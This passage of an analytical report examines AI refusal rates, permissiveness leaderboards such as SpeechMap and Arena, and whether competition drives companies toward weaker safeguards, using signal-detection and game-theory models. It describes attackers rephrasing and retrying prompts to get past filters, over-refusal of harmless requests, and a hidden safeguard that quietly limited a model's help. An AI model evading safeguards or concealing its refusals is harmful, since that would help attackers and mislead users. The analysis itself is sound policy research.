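But the pressure also makes better discrimination more valuable. If the company resets its threshold each time, improving d from 2 to 3 saves about a third more when C_refuse is doubled. The formula doesn't show whether a company would do the research or just raise the threshold, because it leaves out the cost and duration of the research.

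Fallback moves the threshold in the opposite direction. If an answer from a weaker model halves the loss from flagging a harmless request, the best threshold falls by ln 2/d. With d = 2, the share of hazardous requests that reach the stronger model drops from 15.9% to 8.9%. The company also flags more harmless requests, so it would do worse in a ranking that counts fallbacks as refusals.

Real decision-makers may not follow the formula closely. Meyer and Kuchar describe many experiments in which people moved their thresholds less than the costs and probabilities warranted. A company might also adjust too little, or it might overreact to one embarrassing news story.

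### Youden's J

Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for judging medical tests, separates a higher threshold from better discrimination. Applied to refusals, it is the share of hazardous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

In the worked example, J starts at 68.3 percentage points. Raising the threshold lowers it to 62.5, and improving discrimination raises it to 86.6.

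Safeguards with the same J can still make very different errors. With d = 2, a cautious safeguard with its threshold at 0.5 refuses 30.9% of harmless requests and answers 6.7% of hazardous ones. A loose safeguard with its threshold at 1.5 refuses 6.7% of harmless requests and answers 30.9% of hazardous ones. Both have a J of 62.5, but most people would prefer one to the other if the hazardous requests were about nerve agents.

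J also changes little near its peak. When the weight given to over-refusal doubled in the example and the threshold rose from 1 to 1.35, the safeguard let through about 60% more hazardous requests, but J fell by less than three points, which a small test could easily miss.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that J treats the two errors as equally bad only when half of all cases are positive. J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so if hazardous requests are rare, each unsafe answer counts for far more than each needless refusal. For example, when a quarter of patients have a disease, choosing the threshold with the highest J means treating one missed patient as three times as bad as one false alarm.

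The implied ratio is 999 to 1 for an AI model that receives one hazardous request in a thousand, and 999,999 to 1 for a model that receives one in a million. But helping an attacker isn't a thousand times worse when attackers are a thousand times rarer. Nobody chose this ratio, and it may be too high or too low for a given kind of harm. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* similarly argues that in medicine, deciding which error matters more is a clinical judgement, not a statistical one.

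### Changing what is forbidden

A company can also refuse less by changing its rules to allow some requests it used to forbid. This differs from raising a threshold, which increases the risk of answering requests that are still forbidden. Anthropic changed the scope of its safeguard in this way when it allowed vulnerability searches on Fable 5.1.

For many contested requests, the natural remedy is to change the scope of the rules. Claude, for example, cited a rule against flyers about political leaders to the Oversight Board's researchers. A filter that enforced that rule perfectly would refuse every such flyer, so making the filter more accurate wouldn't prevent those refusals. Dropping the rule would, without requiring a looser safeguard against weapons development.

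The same move can hide a loss of safety, because it changes the labels that testers use to measure errors. Suppose a company forbids 100 of the requests in a test and its model answers 16 of them. The company then decides to permit 30 of the 100, and the model answers all 30. If it still answers 16% of the other 70, it answers about 11 of them. Its error rate under the new rules therefore appears unchanged at 16%, even though it now answers 41 of the 100 requests that the old rules forbade.

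Both figures are correct. If the 30 requests were for political flyers, the new rules are probably better and the old ones caused over-refusals. If they were for help with growing dangerous viruses, the company has made its model much more dangerous while reporting the same error rate. An outsider can tell which happened only by reading the rules, or by testing the model before and after the change on a fixed should-refuse set that the company didn't label (prompts that any well-behaved model is expected to refuse).

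### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that hazardous requests have a fixed distribution of scores, but attackers rephrase a request until it looks harmless, which lowers its score. A value of d measured on ordinary test prompts will therefore overstate how well the safeguard works against them. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, a safeguard that answers 15.9% of hazardous requests would answer at least one of four attempts about half the time, and one that answers 30.9% would do so 77% of the time. Attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and a company may notice the pattern and close the account. Still, the error rate on single prompts is a poor guide to the chance that a determined person gets help, which is why Cunningham and colleagues measured how often and how quickly people got past the safeguards.

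A single C_comply also assigns the same cost to every unsafe answer. Most hazardous requests would probably lead to no harm even if a model answered them, but a very few might contribute to many deaths. Raising the threshold lets through the previously blocked requests that the filter rated least dangerous. These need not be the least harmful, because a skilled person may know how to make a harmful request sound routine. A company can partly deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm, with its own costs. One overall rate of unsafe compliance would still not show whether the failures were rude poems or instructions for making toxins.

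The bell curves are an assumption too. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed that both have the same width and did not check this by moving a threshold through its full range. Their estimates of d also changed when they tested the models on a smaller set of requests, so a model has no single true d. Comparing the d of two models makes sense only if both were tested on the same prompts.

Finally, somebody has to decide which requests are hazardous and which answers are unsafe, and people disagree. A human rater who checked 105 of the labels in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study agreed with the automated judge on 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements involved answers that offered safe help. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the two AI judges' ratings of harm often differed, but their figures for over-refusal were very similar. Refusals are easier to recognise than harm, so a project with few volunteers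 and little money can measure over-refusal much more reliably than unsafe compliance.

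## The argument for a race toward weaker safeguards

A company can rise in a public ranking by answering more political prompts, but it usually gets no credit for refusing to help someone plan a poisoning, because nobody hears about the refusal. According to the race argument, companies will loosen their safeguards to rank higher, and each company that does so makes it harder for the others to keep their safeguards in place.

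Dorn made a version of this argument about biology models in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Dorn imagined a student whose work on virus DNA for vaccines sets off a bioterrorism filter and leads to a temporary ban. The student would switch to a rival model with weaker guardrails, and might even pay more for it. Dorn argued that companies therefore have a "perverse incentive to ignore more risks" to reach a wider market. Dorn was writing about lost customers rather than rankings, but a public ranking could show the student which rival to try.

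The full argument has six premises, and each is open to challenge.

1. *Users, buyers or officials care about the scores.* Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse, because defenders can't afford to have a safeguard block their work. But a buyer who measures refusals in security work may not care about a public score for political essays. Refusals may also matter much less than quality. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, objected that a company can restrict its users in harmful ways "and still lead in the market". The clearest evidence would be a change in sales after a score moved and the model did not. SpeechMap's change of judge, which cost Anthropic 3.6 points, was a small natural experiment of this kind. (See "How users react to refusals".)

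2. *Companies respond to the scores.* xAI rewrote the system prompt of Grok 4 Fast after a poor SpeechMap result. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) even includes a permissiveness test of the developer's own, with 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Refusing earned points in three of them, including self-harm, and answering earned points in the other 29. Hermes 4 came top with 57.1, while GPT-5 scored 11.3. But these developers may have wanted permissive models anyway. A company can also respond to criticism without loosening anything. When users complained about a hidden safeguard that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Better evidence would be internal records from a cautious company that tie a loosening to a ranking. (See "How AI companies have responded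 to scores and criticism".)

3. *The cheapest response is a higher threshold.* Editing a system prompt takes minutes and mostly moves the threshold, while better discrimination takes research. For dual-use requests it may also take the kind of user verification that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes. The objection is that a company with a poor score for political speech has another cheap option, which is to change its rules and permit more kinds of political request. Records of what engineers tried first, and what each fix cost, would show which route companies take.

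4. *That loosening spills over to hazardous requests.* Ordinary safety training tends to move both kinds of refusal together, which makes spillover plausible. But many hazardous requests meet a separate classifier, and telling a model to be less squeamish about satire doesn't change that classifier. Nor are models that refuse less always worse at spotting danger. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology prompts, Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher Youden's J, while Kimi K2.6 refused most often of all and had a J near zero. That is a comparison between companies, though, and spillover concerns what happens when one company changes its own model. To detect it, testers would need to run a fixed should-refuse set before and after the change. (See "Whether loosening reaches hazardous requests".)

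5. *One company's loosening raises the pressure on others.* OpenAI wrote something like this into its safety framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause all the same. But rivals may divide the market instead of following each other down. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that strict moderation by the makers of proprietary models lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Such a division could last, if the stricter companies don't much want those prompts.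 To show a race, researchers would have to find companies loosening soon after a rival did, and rule out shared causes such as a new training method.

6. *Opposing costs are too small to stop it.* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why they might be: companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. Yet some costs are plainly large enough to change behavior. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI after his death. Seven more plaintiffs followed, and the company refined its models, according to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026). In that case the family had the chat logs. Tracing a cyberattack or an outbreak to one chatbot's answer could be much harder. Settlements, fines and insurance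 prices would help to put a figure on the costs. (See "Government pressure to loosen and to tighten".)

Companies might still race if they never loosened safeguards on hazardous requests, but the race would be harmless. If one company's loosening put no pressure on its rivals, several companies might still weaken their safeguards, each for its own reasons.

### Rewarding the task that can be measured

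Economists have a general theory of why rewarding one task can harm work on another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

Their starkest result concerns a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's care. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and will divide them as the owner asks. If a job done without any care is worthless even when it finishes on time, the owner should pay a fixed fee, because even a small bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to stop spending any time on care.

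Outsiders can measure how often models comply with unsafe requests, though not very well, and companies have their own reasons to avoid such compliance. If neither were true, it would be better to have no ranking at all, because a ranking would reward companies for answering its prompts while nothing rewarded them for refusing hazardous requests.

The result also depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best reward, α, per unit of the measured task. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, it reduces to:

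α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on the measured task adds to that difficulty. When C₁₂ is positive, the reward should be smaller than B₁ and might be negative. When C₁₂ is negative, the reward should be larger than B₁ because work on one task makes the other easier.

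*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapted the theory to AI benchmarks. In its model, someone publishes a weighted score, and a company divides its effort among activities that can each affect several test items. The paper applied the model to ordinary capability tests, but the model also suits refusal tests well.

Suppose a unit of loosening raises the share of harmless requests answered by one point and lowers the share of hazardous requests refused by one point. A unit of better discrimination between the two kinds of request raises both shares by one point. Doing x units of loosening costs x²/2, and x units of discrimination cost four times as much, 2x². If the score counts only answers to harmless requests, the company increases each activity until doing slightly more would cost as much as the added score is worth. It therefore does one unit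 of loosening and a quarter of a unit of discrimination. Its score rises by 1.25 points, and the share of hazardous requests it refuses falls by 0.75 points.

If the score also gives equal weight to refusing hazardous requests, loosening no longer raises it, because loosening's two effects cancel out. Discrimination raises the score twice as much as before, so the company does half a unit of it, and both measures rise by half a point. With the first score, safety falls only because loosening costs less than discrimination. If the costs were reversed, even a ranking that ignored hazardous requests would make models safer.

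A company can also protect itself by how it divides work among its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. An AI company could have a separate team run its weapons classifier, without judging that team by how often the chatbot refuses political requests.

### A two-company game

A simple game shows when a company would gain by loosening its safeguards. Two companies each start with a payoff of 3, in arbitrary units of business value. If one loosens and the other doesn't, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both loosen, each gets 2. A company that loosens also expects a liability L, its average cost from lawsuits, penalties and lost trust. It can instead improve discrimination, which brings the same ranking benefit at cost c without the added liability.

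| Company's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps its safeguards as they are | Payoff if the rival loosens or improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards as they are | 3 | 1 |
| Loosen | 4 − L | 2 − L |
| Improve discrimination | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Whatever the rival does, loosening is the company's best choice only if L is below both 1 and c. L must be below 1 for loosening to beat standing still, because 4 − L must exceed 3 or 2 − L must exceed 1, depending on the rival's choice. L must be below c for loosening to beat better discrimination.

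With L = 0.5 and c = 2, both companies loosen their safeguards and end up with 1.5 each, half of what they started with. An enforceable agreement to keep their safeguards would leave both better off. With L = 0.5 and c = 0.3, both improve discrimination and end up with 1.7 each. They still lose out, because in this game one company can gain in the ranking only at the other's expense, but their users get fewer needless refusals and no extra unsafe answers. With L = 2 and c = 1.5, neither company changes anything.

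*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios, includes a similar one in which two fictional AI companies negotiate a standard against misuse. The narrator's company does worst if it alone stays strict, and it does worse if both companies loosen than if both stay strict. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a race between AI companies in which developing safely becomes the equilibrium once the risks are high enough, much as a large L stops the loosening here.

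Like C_comply in the earlier cost formula, L covers only costs that matter to the company. Suppose one unit of payoff is worth $10 million and loosening adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that investigators trace to the company. The disaster would have to cost the company more than $10 billion to deter it from loosening, but a company can't lose more than it has.

The game leaves out one part of the race argument, the added pressure to loosen after a rival does, because the gain from loosening is 1 in either case. To include that pressure, suppose that the only company to keep its safeguards gets 0 instead of 1. An established company with L = 1.5 and c = 3 would then keep its safeguards as long as its rival did (3 against 2.5), but would loosen after its rival loosened (0.5 against 0). A newcomer with L = 0.5 and the same c would loosen in any case, which would lead the established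 company to loosen too. If better discrimination cost only 1.2, the established company would choose that instead of loosening.

Newcomers may well face less liability than established companies. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, argue that established companies face more scrutiny from regulators and the public. In their model, a newcomer held to a weaker safety standard can use a finite amount of training data and still outperform an established company with unlimited data. But reputation fixes how lax each company can be, so the established company doesn't respond by lowering its own standard. The model therefore explains why a lax newcomer can enter the market, but it doesn't explain why other companies would lower their standards too.

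*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a theoretical case against a race toward weaker safeguards. In its setup, a provider supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and the businesses pay for the model's safety accidents. An agency that prevents accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

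However, the provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, and providers are the companies being ranked. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety investment never makes the model less useful. That assumption fits a safeguard that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not one that just becomes stricter about what it refuses. The result therefore gives some reason to expect competition to improve safeguards against everyday mistakes, but much less reason to expect it to protect against help with weapons.

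### Other reasons refusals or safeguards might weaken

A fall in refusal rates could be a one-time correction of excess caution. The Future of Free Speech found that refusals declined between its two tests, which could reflect either a correction or a race. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards looks more like a correction. A correction should slow as needless refusals run out, and it need not increase unsafe compliance. In a harmful race, companies would keep loosening safeguards as their rivals did, even after few needless refusals remained.

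A company might also game a test without changing its product much. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training for particular benchmarks as a way to manipulate a ranking. It proves that this manipulation is NP-hard under some methods of combining many tests, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. SpeechMap lacks this protection because its prompts are public and every additional answer raises the score. A model trained on those prompts would score well while still refusing similar unpublished ones. That would mislead users, but it wouldn't weaken the safeguards on hazardous requests.

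The third possibility is a race to deploy first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes developers "rapidly developing, deploying, and applying AI systems" for strategic or economic advantage. In such a race, a company could release a model before making it safe, whatever the model's refusal rate. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. The change concerned the timing of releases, and Anthropic was near the bottom of SpeechMap's ranking that same month.

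*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to deploy first. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

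Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so:

s = μ / (e · n), up to a maximum of 1

When two teams have full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others.

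That ratchet could operate in a permissiveness race too. The effect of μ could also carry over. Teams take more care when capability matters more, and AI companies would likewise gain little from loosening safeguards if customers chose mainly on quality. But a permissiveness race has no finish line, and a company can restore its safeguards the month after loosening them. It also has no single winner, and every lax model can do harm, not only the one in first place.

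Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. When the two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The information in their model is about how close each team is to winning, not how often its product refuses requests, so this result doesn't directly support an argument against publishing rankings.

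## How users react to refusals

A company can lose users over refusals even if nobody publishes a refusal score. To the extent that companies lose users this way, a permissiveness ranking adds to existing pressure. There is good evidence that people dislike refusals, but much less evidence that they leave because of them.

### Refusals in blind votes

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now as Arena, is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and may vote for one or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) explains, so voters judge the answer rather than the company.

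*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request and two answers. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request might be harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for example when someone asks for the current gold price. In a disclaimer, it raises either kind of concern but attempts the task anyway. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

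| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The 8% win rate overstates how well ethical refusals did, because sometimes the other model refused too. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Ethical disclaimers also did worse against ordinary answers, but they still won 27% of the time, so voters minded a warning much less than a refusal.

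Pasch then ran the requests behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags sensitive content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them. Many of the others were for things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals of requests flagged for illegal activity won 15% and lost 34%.

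Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. That is plausible, but both models are also more likely to refuse such a request, which leaves the voter to choose between two refusals. About half of the votes on requests involving illegal activity were ties, and refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won. This isn't surprising, since the voter made the request.

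### How a general leaderboard penalises refusals

Arena turns these votes into a public ranking of models, so its general leaderboard is partly a permissiveness ranking. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of their answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, each ethical refusal lowers a model's expected score by roughly 0.35 of a win.

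Arena's ratings resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model that refused 3% of requests on ethical grounds would score about 7 points below an otherwise identical model that refused none. Better answers that won a model 55% of votes against a previously equal rival would raise its score by about 35 points. Refusals could therefore decide the order of two closely matched models, but a modest improvement in quality would matter more to the ranking.

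SpeechMap's prompts are all contested requests, but Arena's visitors can ask for anything, including help with something illegal. When one model answers such a request and the other refuses, the model that answered has the advantage, so the leaderboard can directly reward unsafe compliance. The reward is small if few visitors make hazardous requests, but nothing in the vote count offsets it.

Some capability tests also penalise refusals. Vals AI, an independent tester, gave Claude Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model came second with 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and fell to 94th place. Its score across the whole Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Here the model was penalised for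 refusing harmless exam questions, which a company could fix by better distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

### AI judges penalise ethical refusals less

Developers often use AI models instead of people to judge answers, in both testing and training. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with human judges.

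Part of the gap between people and GPT-4o comes from ties. When one of the answers was an ethical refusal, people declared a tie 41% of the time and GPT-4o only 19%, while GPT-4o voted against the refusal about as often as people did (50% and 51%). GPT-4o also declared fewer ties on technical refusals, but their win rate rose only from 16% among people to 27% with GPT-4o. In Pasch's adjusted comparison, the penalty for an ethical refusal was 32 percentage points among people and 12 with GPT-4o, while the penalty for a technical refusal was about 20 with both. Pasch calls this extra tolerance for ethical refusals "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from the AI judges' safety training.

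Training a model on Arena votes will therefore push it harder toward answering rather than refusing than relying on an AI judge would. Neither method measures whether a particular refusal was correct, and Pasch does not say whether the people or the AI judges were right.

### The wording of a refusal

A company can also make its refusals less annoying without refusing less. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to imagine making requests for good or bad reasons and to rate the answers. For example, some participants imagined asking for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book, while others imagined asking for them to offend people.

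The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. The intermediate options were a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered a safer alternative, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information on the topic but nothing specific enough to act on. People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive made very little difference on its own.

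Partial compliance is less honest than an open refusal, however. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague answer with no statement that the model is refusing, so users may not realise that the model is holding something back. Users can resent that when they find out, as the complaints about the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 showed. A fuller and more open refusal might achieve some of the same benefit. Among the ethical refusals in Pasch's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher, though Pasch did not test whether length caused the difference.

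Wording refusals better would do little to improve a company's SpeechMap ranking, because SpeechMap counts an evasive answer as no better than a refusal. Current training may not encourage better-worded refusals either. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance, and that reward models often scored it below other kinds of refusal.

The participants were playing roles and reading prepared answers, so a refusal did not interrupt a real task. People who need an answer might be less satisfied with a polite, vague reply.

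### Whether people leave after a refusal

An Arena vote shows which answer someone preferred, not whether a refusal would make that person stop using a product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring this using logs of real conversations with 15 models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer an almost identical request from someone else. Kireyev compared how often refused users and answered users sent another message, adjusting for the request's content and apparent risk.

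Kireyev had enough data to study 13 combinations of a model and a pool of conversations. In seven, a refusal made people less likely to continue the conversation, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever the model does. For Koala-13B, an early open model, people continued 21 points less often after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and could have been zero.

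The effect of a refusal on whether users continued chatting also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample weighted toward risky requests. In one pool of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Those users kept chatting to get past the safeguard, so continuation does not always indicate satisfaction.

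Kireyev's method costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, so a company with its own logs can find out which refusals drive people away without waiting for a public ranking. Kireyev warns that a company could use the same measurements to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

Ending one conversation is a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription. The logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev cautions against applying the figures to consumer products. The models are also old. The largest effect, 17.4 points, was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. The votes in Pasch's study also concern models several generations behind today's.

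Chatbot users can leave easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave full details of the chatbots they used, 82% used at least two. "Censorship", which included over-refusal and blocked creative work, was the second most common frustration. It came up in 15.3% of the responses about frustrations, behind false information at 22.4%.

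Complaints about censorship were concentrated on ChatGPT and Claude, yet both ranked in the top three for user satisfaction, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, but their satisfaction with Grok was only 3.50. Fourteen people had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, and six had switched to Grok. These samples are far too small to rank the companies (only 26 people rated Grok), but the results suggest that people can be annoyed by refusals and still prefer the chatbot that refuses.

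### Where the refused requests go

If people take refused requests elsewhere, a strict company might lose only those requests. Kireyev and Vitorino found that the market was divided this way between proprietary and open-source models. They used LMArena data to estimate how people choose between safe and risky prompts, and which model's answer they prefer when some models may refuse. They then calculated how different moderation policies would affect each model's market share. Proprietary models had better answers and larger shares despite refusing more often.

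This division weakens the argument for a race in one respect. In the two-company game, the payoff for a company that kept its safeguards fell from 3 to 1 when its rival loosened. If the strict company lost only its risky prompts, its payoff would fall less and it would have less reason to loosen its own safeguards.

But this division may not last. A proprietary company that loosened its safeguards would offer better answers and fewer refusals, so it could attract users who now send risky prompts to open models. Developers of weaker models would then have to become even more permissive or find another advantage. The pressure to loosen safeguards might therefore be strongest on companies that have little else to offer.

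Kireyev and Vitorino found that uniform moderation rules, the obvious remedy for a race toward weaker safeguards, could increase market concentration in favour of proprietary models. Open models would lose the one segment where their permissiveness made up for lower quality. Leading companies would therefore have a commercial reason to support common rules, and regulators would have to weigh safety against competition. The rules would also be difficult to enforce, because users can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded.

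These market shares are calculated from votes by Arena's visitors, who don't pay for the models or commit to one. People who do may choose differently.

### Business customers

Switching models is harder for a business than for someone with two chatbots open, because the business may have built a model into its software, set up its access to internal tools and written policies around it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes these switching costs as substantial but not insurmountable when the difference in price and performance is large enough. A business is therefore unlikely to switch because a model occasionally refuses a minor request, such as writing a poem, but a security team would have a much stronger reason to switch if the model refused one in five of its legitimate requests.

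Anthropic has won business customers despite its low rank on SpeechMap. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. Willison reported that in 2026, a few months after SpeechMap ranked it 20th, Anthropic told investors it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. It might have won more with fewer refusals, but businesses evidently cared more about other things than a public score for political speech.

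Spending on individual models is harder to interpret. Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 companies. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models, well ahead of Claude Fable, a newer model with stricter safeguards. Willison attributes Fable's lower popularity to its price. Its broad classifiers may also have deterred some customers, but billing records can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare spending by biology and security companies before and after Anthropic relaxed the safeguards in their fields, with the price unchanged.

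## How AI companies have responded to scores and criticism

The clearest response to a permissiveness ranking came from xAI. Its models usually score above 90% on SpeechMap, but Grok 4 Fast scored only about 78%. According to SpeechMap, someone at xAI asked for a retest a little while after the results came out. xAI had edited the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. On the retest, the score for the version that reasons before answering rose from 77.5% to 94.1%, and the score for the version that answers straight away rose from 77.9% to 97.9%. SpeechMap's developer, xlr8harder, called this the project's "first major success".

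The wording suggests that xAI made this easy fix within weeks, so at least one company watches its score and will act on it quickly. The ranking may not have changed what xAI wanted, though. Its other models were already very permissive, so the score may only have alerted xAI to a defect, as a customer complaint might have done. This account comes from xlr8harder, not xAI.

xAI's later record doesn't look like that of a company chasing first place. Grok 4.20's low score without reasoning cost xAI the lead in March 2026, although xAI could have run SpeechMap's public prompts before the release. Xlr8harder's suggested explanations are mundane: training a model to reason can skew its other behavior if nobody keeps an eye on it, or xAI may have tuned the model only in its reasoning mode.

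SpeechMap has no hazardous prompts, so the retest can't show whether Grok 4 Fast also became more willing to help with something dangerous. There is some reason to think it didn't. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a description of the model for cloud customers, xAI trained it to refuse requests involving weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and used system prompts for honesty and political objectivity. An edit to the political instructions could therefore leave the trained refusals unchanged. But Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing a system prompt tends to shift the refusal thresholds for harmless and hazardous requests together.

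Grok's scores changed enough that it matters whether the edit affected every kind of request or only political ones. In the bell-curve model, the change is equivalent to raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations for the reasoning version and 1.3 for the other. If the edit had raised a single threshold for all requests, a safeguard that started at d = 2 and t = 1 would have gone from answering 16% of hazardous requests to answering 42% with the smaller increase and 60% with the larger. If the edit affected only political requests, the figure would have stayed at 16%.

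xAI had already used the system prompt to deal with a different kind of criticism. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI edited the prompt and published the changes, as Willison recorded, including a new line telling the model to rely on its own analysis. The same quick fix can make a model more careful as well as less.

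Competition at the top of the ranking is also weak evidence of a race. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1%, just above Grok 4 at 98%, and xlr8harder wrote of "developing competition". But Mistral's models had been permissive since the company's earliest releases, before SpeechMap existed.

### The companies that stayed near the bottom

Anthropic and OpenAI ranked 18th and 16th in the first edition of the SpeechMap Index. They could also have edited their system prompts, and they had more to gain. Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 29.0% of the requests, or 35.8% when it reasoned first, according to SpeechMap's March 2026 update. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50.7%. By then, SpeechMap had been publishing scores for almost a year.

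Anthropic may have noticed its score but decided that other things mattered more, because it was winning business customers anyway. However, it has acted when customers complained about refusals.

### Claude 2.1 and Claude 3

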